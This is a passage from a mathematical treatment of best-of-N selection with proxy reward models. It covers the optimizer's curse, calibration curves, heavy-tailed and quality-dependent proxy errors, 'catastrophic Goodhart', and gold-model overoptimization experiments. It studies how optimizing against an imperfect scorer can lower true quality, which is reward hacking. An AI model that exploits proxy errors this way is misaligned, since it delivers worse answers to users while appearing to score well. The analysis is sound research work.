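The rule is too pessimistic because √(2 ln N) overstates the expected maximum much more at N = 10 than at N = 10,000. The error is even larger when the rule is used to estimate how many answers a proxy needs to match a perfect judge. To match a perfect judge with 10 answers, a proxy with ρ = 0.5 needs 10,000 answers according to the rule but only about 570 according to the exact values. The rule is closer for a better proxy. With ρ = 0.9, choosing from 10,000 answers is equivalent to a perfect judge choosing from about 1,700 by the rule and about 2,300 by the exact values.

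### The optimizer's curse

Quality improves with N in this model, but by less than the proxy score does. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. Then ρ² is the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality. If ρ = 0.5, noise has three times the variance of quality, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2σ. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 6.48σ above the mean, but the quality of that answer averages only 1.62σ above it. The remaining 4.86σ is the average proxy error of the chosen answer, although the error averages zero over all answers.

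This is regression to the mean. An answer gets a very high score partly by being good and partly through a favourable error, and the two contribute in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues write the average quality at a given score s, for noise with mean zero, as

μ + (s − μ) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

In the example, the fraction is 1/4, so a quarter of any lead in score is real.

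The same effect occurs whenever people choose between options by comparing uncertain estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

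Disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in value, since errors then affect the choice less. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. An error in the simulation had made the paper's figures too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them. The gap below is the difference between the true values of neighbouring options.

| Gap between true values | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
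|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards a prior expectation before any comparison. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. For Gaussian rewards, the correction multiplies every score's distance from the mean by ρ². This makes the quality forecast accurate but preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N still returns the same answer.

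A correction can improve the choice only if it differs between answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then subtract from each answer's score a penalty that grows with the network's prediction error on that answer. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that this improves expected quality over plain best-of-N by order √(ln N), the same order as the entire Gaussian gain. The proof needs strong assumptions about the model, the reward and the network.

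The optimizer's curse reduces the gain from extra samples but doesn't make it negative. Gao and colleagues point out that under the Gaussian formula, quality must keep rising with the proxy reward, but in their experiments it did not. Yu and colleagues also saw a decline. On the GSM8K word problems, best-of-N accuracy with the OASST reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. To describe such curves, we need a more general relation between score and quality than a single correlation.

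### The calibration curve

The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the proxy reward. Let V_N be the expected quality of the chosen answer. The chosen answer's quantile has density N u^(N−1). Once we know that quantile, the scores of the losing answers tell us nothing more about the winner's quality, because the answers are independent. Averaging Q over the chosen quantile therefore gives

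V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

This is the formula for the expected maximum with Q in place of F⁻¹. Gui and colleagues credit it to Khalaf and colleagues. In the Gaussian case, Q(u) is μ plus ρσ times the standard normal quantile at u, which gives the earlier result.

This formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing transformation to the proxy reward doesn't change Q or V_N. Such a transformation can turn a light tail into a heavy one, as in the earlier conversion from exponential to Pareto rewards, so a heavy-tailed proxy reward doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

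The ordinary correlation does depend on the scale. If Gaussian scores with standard deviation 1 have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, replacing each score S by e^S lowers the correlation to 0.38, although best-of-N still picks the same answers. Putting 0.38 into the Gaussian formula would underestimate the gain by about a quarter. Converting the ranks to normal quantiles before computing the correlation avoids this error.

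Even a correlation based on ranks says little about large N. For N = 2, the weight in the integral is 2u, and therefore

V_2 − V_1 = 2 Cov(U, R)

where U is the score quantile of a random answer and R its quality. The covariance between rank and quality fixes the gain from the second answer exactly. The gains from later answers depend on the rest of Q.

### The value of one more answer

Suppose that N answers already exist and we draw another. It changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. In that case the chosen quantile jumps upward, and quality changes by however much Q rises or falls over the interval it crosses. The jump crosses a particular level u if the current best is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new answer is above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q gives what Gui and colleagues call the marginal-value identity. For a smooth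 Q with slope Q′, it is

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) Q′(u) du

The weight u^N (1 − u) peaks at u = N/(N+1), which is about the 99th percentile when N = 100. A 101st answer therefore helps if Q slopes upward around there, and the slope near the median hardly matters.

The same argument applies to a finite candidate pool, using the quality at each rank. In the pool of four scores from Lambert's table, the two middle answers were correct and the other two wrong. From the lowest rank to the highest, quality is 0, 1, 1, 0, so it rises by 1 after the first rank and falls by 1 after the third. When N goes from 1 to 2, the selected answer moves past the rise with probability 1/4 and past the fall with probability 1/4, so the gain and the loss cancel. When N goes from 2 to 3, the selected answer can no longer move past the rise, because the higher-scoring of two different answers is already above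 the first rank. It still moves past the fall with probability 1/4, so accuracy drops from 0.50 to 0.25.

### Why quality can't fall unless Q does

All the weights in the identity are positive, so if Q never falls, V_N never falls as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the curve of V_N against N has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q (the shape theorem).

If Q has a single peak, rising up to quantile c and falling above it, the best N is the first one at which the marginal value is zero or negative. To see why, we can divide the marginal value by c^N, which doesn't affect its sign. The weights become (u/c)^N (1 − u). As N grows, they shrink for every u below c, where Q rises, and grow for every u above c, where Q falls. The positive part of the marginal value can therefore only shrink, and the negative part can only grow in size, so once another answer has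 stopped helping, no later one will help.

The general proof repeats this step, treating N as a continuous variable. Let c be the last turning point of Q. Dividing the marginal value by c^N again and differentiating with respect to N gives the same integral with an extra factor ln(u/c). This factor is negative below c and positive above it, so it reverses the sign of Q′ only below c. The stretches on either side of c now have the same sign, which removes one turning point. After enough repetitions, no turning points are left and the integral has no zeros. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more zero than its derivative, so each step back adds at most one zero. The marginal value can therefore change sign at most as often as Q turns. Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials has a similar proof.

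A fall in Q doesn't always make V_N decline. If Q dips around the median and then recovers, V_N may still rise at every N. But as N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top quantiles, and V_N approaches the value of Q at the very top. So if Q falls all the way from some quantile to the top, V_N must eventually decline.

The theorem also holds for benchmark averages, with Q averaged over the prompts. If easy prompts peak at a lower quantile than hard ones, the averaged Q may have two peaks even though each prompt has one. Stopping at the first useless answer is then no longer safe. For finite pools, every turn in the best-of-N curve requires a turn in the pool's own quality-by-rank profile, though noise may cause both.

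### A single-peaked example

Suppose that an answer at score quantile u is correct with probability

Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u − 0.6u^k

The last term represents a defect in the scorer that matters only near the top of the ranking, and a larger k narrows the range it affects. With k = 20, accuracy rises from 30% at the bottom to 70% at the 85th percentile, then falls to 20% at the top. With k = 200, accuracy reaches 78% at the 97th percentile before falling to the same 20%.

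The average of u^k over chosen answers is N/(N+k), so

V_N = 0.3 + 0.5 · N/(N+1) − 0.6 · N/(N+k)

| N | Accuracy with k = 20 | Accuracy with k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.688 |
| 13 | 0.528 | 0.728 |
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.595 |
| 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.300 |

With k = 20, the best N is 4, because a fifth answer adds 0.017 through the rising term but loses 0.020 through the defect. From N = 14 on, best-of-N is worse than taking one answer at random. With k = 200, the best N is 13. Confining the defect to a range ten times narrower increases the best N only by a factor of about √10, because the gain from each additional answer through the rising term shrinks as 1/N², while the loss from the defect stays nearly constant at small N.

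At N = 100, one of these two scorers picks a correct answer twice as often as the other, but the usual measure of a reward model would hardly distinguish them. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the first ranks the correct one higher 61% of the time and the second 66%.

Whether Q turns down at the top for a real reward model depends on how its errors are distributed, especially in their upper tail.

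### A regression model with an exact target

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan study a model in which they can calculate the effect of a misguided judge. The true answer to each input is a number given by a linear rule. A linear model learns this rule from noisy examples by Bayesian regression. For a new input, the model's sampled answers follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The judge has its own target for the right answer and scores each sample by minus its squared distance from that target. A sample's true error is its squared distance from the true answer.

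If the judge's target is exactly right, best-of-N returns the sample closest to the truth. Let f be the density of the samples at the true answer. For large N, the distance to the closest sample is approximately exponential with mean 1/(2Nf), so its square averages 1/(2N²f²). Inserting the normal density gives Halder and Pehlevan's result:

error ≈ π s² e^(Δ²/s²) / N²

where Δ is the distance between m and the true answer. If Δ is zero, ten samples reduce the error from s² to about 0.03s². If Δ is 3s, the exponential factor is about 8,100, and the formula applies only once N is in the hundreds or more. The scores here have a ceiling at zero and belong to the Weibull domain with c = 1/2, for which the gap to the ceiling shrinks as 1/N².

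The fast decline depends on the answer being a single number. If an answer consisted of d numbers that all had to be right, the closest of N samples would be at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from the correct answer, and the squared error would fall only as N^(−2/d). For d = 10, halving the squared error would take 32 times as many samples.

A judge with the wrong target pulls the choice towards the wrong value. Suppose that m equals the true answer but the judge's target is off by b. Samples at distance r from the target can lie on either side of it, and the side nearer the truth is more likely by a factor of e^(2br/s²). Their average squared error is

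b² + r² − 2br · tanh(br/s²)

Higher scores mean smaller r. If b is less than s/√2 (about 0.71s), this error falls steadily as r shrinks, so more samples always help. If b is larger, the error is lowest at some positive r and rises again as r approaches zero. The calibration curve then has a single peak, and the shape theorem implies a finite best N. For b = s, the best N is two. The expected error is s² for one sample, 0.77s² for two, 0.79s² for three and 0.95s² for ten, and it returns to s² as N grows.

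Halder and Pehlevan derive their own finite best N for a softer method of selection. It returns each sample with probability proportional to e^(score/T), and best-of-N is the limit as the temperature T goes to zero. Their calculation assumes that T is much larger than s². With t = T/(2s²), and again with m equal to the true answer, the best N is approximately

(4/3) · t* / (t* − t), where t* = 3(1 + b²/s²)

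provided that t is below t*. Above t*, more samples always help. For t = 10, a finite best N requires b to exceed about 1.5s, twice the threshold for best-of-N. Soft selection tolerates a worse judge because it follows the judge's scores less closely, which also means that it gains less from a good one.

If the model's mean m is wrong, soft selection can do better with a judge whose target is slightly wrong than with one whose target is correct. Soft selection moves the output only part of the way from m to the target, so a target somewhat beyond the true answer can bring the output closer to that answer.

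Halder and Pehlevan compared these predictions with results on GSM8K. When the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that checks each step of a solution, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 77% to 87%. With the general-purpose Mistral-7B-Instruct as judge, it rose by only one percentage point. Under the stronger judge, the error rate of best-of-N fell roughly as a power of N, but with an exponent different from 2, which is unsurprising because these answers are scored as right or wrong rather than by squared distance from the truth. Under the weaker judge with a very short prompt, soft selection had its lowest error at a finite N. That curve was noisy, and Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

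## How the tail of the proxy's error decides the outcome

Suppose that a scorer rates each answer by its true quality plus an error:

S = R + ε

Let S be the proxy reward, R the true quality, and ε the proxy's error, which is independent of R. A very high score requires high quality, a large error, or some of both. The tails of R and ε determine which is most likely, and therefore what best-of-N returns when N is large.

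### How an answer reaches a high score

A proxy score of 10 could come from quality R = 5 plus error ε = 5, or from quality 10 with no error. If R and ε are independent standard normals, the probability density of a split is proportional to e^(−(R² + ε²)/2). The exponent is −25 for the even split and −50 for the other, so the even split is far more likely. In this case, high-scoring answers combine high quality with large positive error, as in the optimizer's curse.

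With densities proportional to e^(−√x), the exponent is −4.5 for the even split and −3.2 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided split is now more likely. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, uses this example. With these densities, an extreme score comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. For tails like e^(−x^c), the most likely split changes from even to lopsided as c falls below 1, the exponential case.

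### Two limit theorems

Kwa and colleagues study how average quality changes when we keep only answers scoring above a threshold t and then raise t. Best-of-N does the same with a random threshold, the second-highest score among the N answers. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all possible answers that score higher. If scores have no upper limit, the second-highest score rises past every fixed level as N grows, so the theorems apply to best-of-N too.

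Their theorem for light-tailed errors assumes that P(ε > t+1) / P(ε > t) tends to zero as t grows, and that quality has a finite mean and no upper limit. The average quality of answers that pass the threshold t then grows without limit as t rises. For any quality level c, an answer with quality below c needs an error above t − c to pass, but an answer with quality above c + 1 passes with any error above t − c − 1. By assumption, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1 as t rises, so nearly all answers that pass have quality of at least c, however high c is.

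The growth can be too slow to matter. If quality is Gaussian and its correlation with the score is 0.01, quality rises by only 0.03 standard deviations at N = 1,000 and 0.06 at N = 10 billion.

The theorem for heavy-tailed errors has three assumptions. Quality has a finite mean. The error is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of quality is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t: for some p > 1,

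t^p · P(R > t) / P(ε > t) → 0

Under these assumptions, the average quality of answers that score above the threshold t returns to the model's ordinary average as t grows, so the highest-scoring answers end up no better on average than random ones.

Heavy tails have this effect because they fall off so slowly. At a threshold of 10, an answer of quality 1 needs an error above 9, and an answer of quality 0 needs one above 10. If errors are standard normal, the better answer is 15,000 times as likely to pass. If errors have a Pareto tail with index 2, it is only 23% more likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 only 2%. With heavy-tailed errors, passing a high threshold therefore provides almost no information about quality. Most of the proof shows that answers of extraordinary quality are too rare to change this.

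Exponential errors satisfy neither theorem, because P(ε > t+1) / P(ε > t) is then a constant between zero and one.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A commenter on the blog post objected that returning to the starting point isn't catastrophic. Kwa and colleagues replied that the name alluded to "catastrophic forgetting", the term for a neural network losing one skill while it learns another.

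They also pointed out that independent errors can't push average quality below the starting point. A better answer needs a smaller error to pass any given score threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass, and the answers that pass are at least as good on average as answers overall. In best-of-N, the winner is the answer that passes the threshold set by the runner-up's score. With independent errors, it is therefore at least as good on average as a single random answer, for any N.

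### A simulation up to N = 65,536

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for N up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each N. Quality had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a Pareto-like tail with index ν. Errors had a standard deviation of 1, except for one distribution with infinite variance.

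With normal errors, quality rose over the whole range of N. With lognormal errors, or t errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it rose at first and then fell. In five of the six combinations of error and quality distributions, the fall began at an N of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for quality, quality peaked at a much larger N. With the infinite-variance errors, selection hardly improved quality at any N.

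One of the five declines, with t-distributed quality and lognormal error, is surprising because a t distribution has a heavier tail than any lognormal, so quality should eventually recover. But if the error is a standard lognormal scaled to the stated standard deviation, the tail of quality overtakes the error's only at scores that about one answer in 10^63 reaches, so the error has the heavier tail over the range of scores that any feasible N can reach.

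### Best-of-N compared with a KL penalty

The same paper's main result concerns reinforcement learning, which often penalises KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have a high average score with almost no KL divergence. For example, suppose the original model's scores have a Pareto tail with index 3 and minimum 1, so one answer in a million scores above 100. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above 10,000 in 0.01% of cases, the gain is the same but the KL divergence falls to 0.002 nats.

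Best-of-N can't single out rare answers in this way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail of the reward is no heavier than e^(−x^θ), the expected reward of best-of-N is at most of order (ln N)^(1/θ), and concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem. But this bound limits only the proxy reward. With θ = 1/2, the errors can still be subexponential, and if quality has a light enough tail, the expected quality of the selected answer still returns to the average over all answers as N grows.

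### When quality is heavy-tailed too

Suppose that quality has a Pareto-like tail with P(R > x) ≈ A·x^(−a), and the error has one with P(ε > x) ≈ B·x^(−b). A very large sum almost always has a single large part, so the two probabilities add:

P(S > t) ≈ A·t^(−a) + B·t^(−b)

The first term divided by the sum is the share of extreme scores that come from high quality.

If the indices are equal, this share is A/(A + B) at every high threshold. If errors are k times as large as quality at every quantile, then B = k^a·A and the share is 1/(1 + k^a). With a = 3 and errors twice as large as quality, one extreme score in nine comes from quality. The average quality of the chosen answer still grows as N^(1/3), but about eight times in nine the user gets an ordinary answer with a huge error. With tails like e^(−√x), the share changes with the threshold, and if errors are twice as large as quality,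 almost all extreme scores come from errors once the threshold is high enough.

If quality has the heavier tail (a < b), its share tends to one. If the gap between the tails is also large enough, the theorem for heavy-tailed errors applies with quality and error swapped, so the average error of the chosen answer tends to the average error over all answers.

If the error has the heavier tail (a > b), the share of answers scoring above t because of their quality shrinks as t^(−(a−b)). But each of these answers has quality above t, so they add an amount proportional to t^(1−(a−b)) to the average. This amount vanishes only if a is greater than b + 1, which is why the theorem includes the factor t^p. With a = 2.5 and b = 2, nearly every chosen answer has ordinary quality, but average quality still grows without limit, roughly as N^0.25.

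If errors are usually small, a heavier error tail can matter only under very strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, computed a case with a = 6 and b = 2.5, in which the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of quality's. Selecting by score became harmful only within the top one in four million. The approximation above gives a similar result, since the two tails cross at a score of about 14.5, which quality alone exceeds about once in nine million answers.

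### Quality with a maximum

Many measures of quality have a maximum, such as full marks or a correct answer. Average quality can't then grow without limit, and Gui and colleagues work out where it ends up. Let p be the density of the error, and let

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) ln p(t)

be the relative rate at which it falls. If an answer with score s has one more unit of quality, it needs one less unit of error, which raises the log-odds of that explanation by about ψ(s). Suppose that ψ tends to a limit λ as the error grows. Each quality level r then ends up with its original probability multiplied by e^(λr), and the average quality of the top-scoring answers tends to

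E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, ψ(t) = t/σ² grows without bound, and quality approaches its maximum. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails with scale b, ψ is constant at 1/b for positive errors, so quality levels off between its average and its maximum. For Student-t errors, ψ falls to zero and quality returns to its average.

The plateau is easy to derive when quality has only two values. Let a share μ of answers be correct (R = 1) and the rest wrong (R = 0). A correct answer with score s has error s − 1, and a wrong one has error s. The odds that the answer is correct are therefore

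μ/(1 − μ) · p(s − 1)/p(s)

For Laplace errors, the density ratio is exactly e^(1/b) at any score above 1. With μ = 0.3 and b = 0.71, which gives the errors a standard deviation of 1, the odds that an answer scoring above 1 is correct are 0.43 × 4.11 = 1.76, so 64% of such answers are correct. In best-of-20, the top score exceeds 1 in more than 99% of runs, so further samples hardly raise accuracy.

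The table gives the chance that an answer is correct at several scores, again with μ = 0.3 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

With t-distributed errors, about one answer in 490 scores above 5 and one in 4,300 above 10, so the decline occurs at realistic values of N. With Gaussian errors, one answer in 130 scores above 3 but only one in 100,000 scores above 5, so the last few points of accuracy require many more samples.

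El-Mhamdi and Hoang had found the same plateau for quality spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors. When the mean error is small, the plateau is about one mean error below the maximum quality, or 0.90 for a mean error of 0.1. They also explain why the very highest scores tend to go to worse answers when errors follow a power law. Power-law errors above a threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. A worse answer needs a larger error to reach a given score, so it also overshoots that score by more on average. With tail index 3, answers of quality 0 that score above 20 average 30, while those of quality 1 average 29.5.

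For lognormal errors, their numerical calculations showed quality rising, falling and then rising again, though they doubted the numerics. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because ψ tends to zero for lognormal errors, so quality must return to its average.

These are limits for very large N, but Gui and colleagues also prove a result for every N. If ψ never decreases, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. By the shape theorem, best-of-N then never gets worse with more samples. Errors with this property have a log-concave density, as Gaussian and Laplace errors do. The condition is also necessary, since for any smooth error density that is not log-concave, some two-valued distribution of quality makes the calibration curve fall somewhere.

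### Tests with synthetic scores

Gui and colleagues tested the three regimes by simulation. Quality was uniform with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its maximum was √3 ≈ 1.73. They scaled the errors to give six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers for each combination. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

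| Errors | Predicted limit | Result for N up to 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Best quality | Still rising at all six correlations |
| Laplace | Plateau | No clear decline |
| t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Average | Clear decline at all six correlations |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | Average | No clear decline |
| t, 30 degrees of freedom | Average | Still rising at all six correlations |

The last row is consistent with the theory, because a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is log-concave out to √ν times its scale, and the calibration curve can turn down only beyond that. When errors are large compared with the range of quality, the best N is therefore roughly 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard t variable. This gives 11 for ν = 3 and about 200 for ν = 10, but 330,000 for ν = 30.

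The decline is also very slow. Far past the peak, the advantage over a random answer shrinks as N^(−1/ν), so halving it takes 2^ν times as many samples, or about a billion times as many for ν = 30. No experiment of ordinary size could distinguish errors with ν = 30 from Gaussian ones, even though the limits as N grows are as different as they can be.

A better scorer delayed the decline in quality and made it smaller, but it couldn't change the limit that quality approaches as N grows. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95, and the drop shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at N = 128 and dropped by only 0.02.

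### Errors that depend on quality

So far the error has had the same distribution for every answer. Suppose instead that errors are Gaussian with mean zero at every level of quality, but that their standard deviation σ(r) depends on the quality r. The log-density of score s for an answer of quality r is then

−(s − r)² / (2σ(r)²) − ln σ(r) + constant

For large s, the term s²/(2σ(r)²) outweighs the other terms, and it is smallest where σ(r) is largest. Gui and colleagues prove that the quality of the top-scoring answers therefore tends to the quality level where the errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than random choice.

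Suppose a third of answers have quality 0, a third have quality 1 and a third have quality 2. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 in the first group, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The average quality over all answers is 1.

| Score | One answer in … scores higher | Average quality at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 260 | 0.79 |
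| 6 | 1,700 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 90,000 | 0.07 |

Choosing among a few samples helps, but when N is several hundred, the chosen answer is typically worse than a random one. Yano and colleagues find the same pattern for answers graded only as right or wrong, when the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers.

Gui and colleagues simulated a version with continuous quality, in which the errors of the worst answers were 7.4 times as variable as those of the best. Quality clearly declined at four of the six correlations. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94. Since quality could never exceed 1.73, it must have ended below the average of zero. At a correlation of 0.8, quality fell by 0.60 after N = 32, although the scorer ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. When the best answers had the most variable errors instead, quality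 was highest at N = 512 in all six cases.

Making a scorer more accurate can even hurt if it improves only on the best answers. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. The scorer's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and it rates all others perfectly. If every answer had these errors, average quality would grow without limit as the score rose. But when excellent answers are scored perfectly, very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors. Answers scoring 2 have an average quality of 0.88, and those scoring 5 average 0.33. The average approaches 1 as the score rises further, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because better middling answers need smaller errors to reach a given high score.

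Equal variance doesn't guarantee safety either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors with mean zero and the same variance at every quality level, but with a power-law tail that is slightly heavier for worse answers. If quality has no lower limit, the average quality of the top-scoring answers falls to minus infinity.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies correlation between quality and error. If the two are jointly Gaussian and quality has the larger variance, average quality still grows in proportion to the score threshold, at a rate that depends on the correlation. In the paper's second example, quality is exponential with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail overall but tends to be larger for worse answers. Average quality among the top scores then falls to zero, the lowest possible value. The paper reports that it falls faster when the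 error has a lighter tail, contrary to what one would expect.

That surprise comes from measuring quality against the score. In their example, the average quality of answers with errors above x equals the share of answers with errors that large. Since errors dominate at high scores, the answer best-of-N picks has an average quality of about 2/N, whatever the tail index. A lighter tail only makes a given score rarer.

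### How credible independence is

For some scorers, the error cannot be independent of quality. If quality is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a scorer that returns the probability that an answer is correct can only underrate correct answers and overrate wrong ones, so its error must depend on quality unless it is always zero. The error could be independent only on another scale, such as log-odds.

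Results on real tasks can also rule out independence. If errors are independent, best-of-N is never worse on average than a single answer, either on one prompt or across many. Yet Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N with any of three reward models did worse than a single random answer on a set of coding problems. No order-preserving rescaling of the scores can reconcile this result with independent errors.

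Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt the assumption that errors are independent of quality. The reward models they examined had roughly normal scores, and with such scores, independent errors should not make quality decline. But Gao and colleagues had found declines with their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in Gao and colleagues' models.

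There is a general reason to expect the proxy's error to depend on the answer's quality. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that proxies usually fail because they stop tracking quality in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until someone fills the world with pictures of smiling faces. Such errors are concentrated in particular types of answer, which may be especially bad.

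El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar case, in which they chose settings for a recommendation algorithm using a model of its users that underestimated how quickly people get hooked on what they have already seen. Across 100,000 random settings, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction had an actual satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

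### What the scores alone can show

If errors are independent, light-tailed scores do imply light-tailed errors. At least half of all answers have quality at or above the median m, and any of these with an error above x − m scores above x. Therefore

P(ε > x − m) ≤ 2·P(S > x)

and the upper tail of the error can't be much heavier than that of the scores. Without independence, a large error can go with very low quality, so that the score looks ordinary. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take it more seriously, because a disastrous answer with an average score has an enormous error.

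Heavy-tailed scores are harder to interpret. If quality is Gaussian and errors have a Pareto tail with index 3, the average quality of the chosen answer eventually returns to the average for all answers as N grows. If the two distributions are swapped, the scores have exactly the same distribution, but the average quality of the chosen answer grows as N^(1/3).

The domain of attraction isn't always enough to predict the outcome either. With bounded quality, Gaussian errors lead to the best quality, Laplace errors to a plateau and lognormal errors to the average, although all three belong to the Gumbel domain. Scores in the Fréchet domain do imply an eventual return to the average if quality is bounded and errors are independent. But rescaling the scores can change their domain, so this inference holds only on the scale where the errors are independent and additive.

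A sample of answers with known quality is more informative. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the share of low-quality answers that score above each level, with the share on a logarithmic scale. Answers of the same quality differ in score only because of their errors, so the slope of this plot at high scores estimates λ. Repeating the plot for better answers tests whether the error is independent of quality. If it is, the curves should have the same shape and differ only by a sideways shift.

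## Preference tasks: predicted and measured curves

Tasks such as summarizing Reddit posts have no answer key, so true quality means what people prefer. Measuring that preference along a whole best-of-N curve is expensive. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 comparisons. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, and at that price each value of N would cost about $3,000. Most measured curves therefore come from experiments that replace the human judge with a large reward model.

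### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered varied written instructions. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters then labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully.

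For each proxy, they computed the average gold score of the chosen answer at every N, on a scale where a single answer averages zero. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, so that d² = ln N − (N−1)/N. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

with constants α and β for each proxy. This is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

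Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying different forms on data up to N = 1,000. They sampled up to N = 60,000 only afterward, and the curves continued as the formula predicted. This was a real forecast, but it extrapolated less far than the range of N suggests, because d increases by only 30% between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000.

The constants change smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so the peak for one size can be predicted from the others. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion parameters raised the starting quality and reduced the gain from selection, but the peak stayed at almost the same KL divergence.

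The rise and fall also appeared in a much smaller experiment in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024). Its gold model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its proxies had 1 billion and were trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples. The proxies' rank correlations with the gold model averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. The Gaussian formula predicts that quality keeps rising with N whenever the correlation is positive.

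### A parabola from order statistics

Gao and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data. It also follows from order statistics if the calibration curve has a certain shape. The derivation below is not in their paper.

Convert each answer's proxy quantile u to a normal score z, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability u. A random answer's z is then standard normal, whatever the proxy's scale, and the chosen answer's z is the largest of N standard normal draws. Now suppose that the average true quality of answers with normal score z is a concave quadratic:

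μ + az − b(z² − 1), with b > 0

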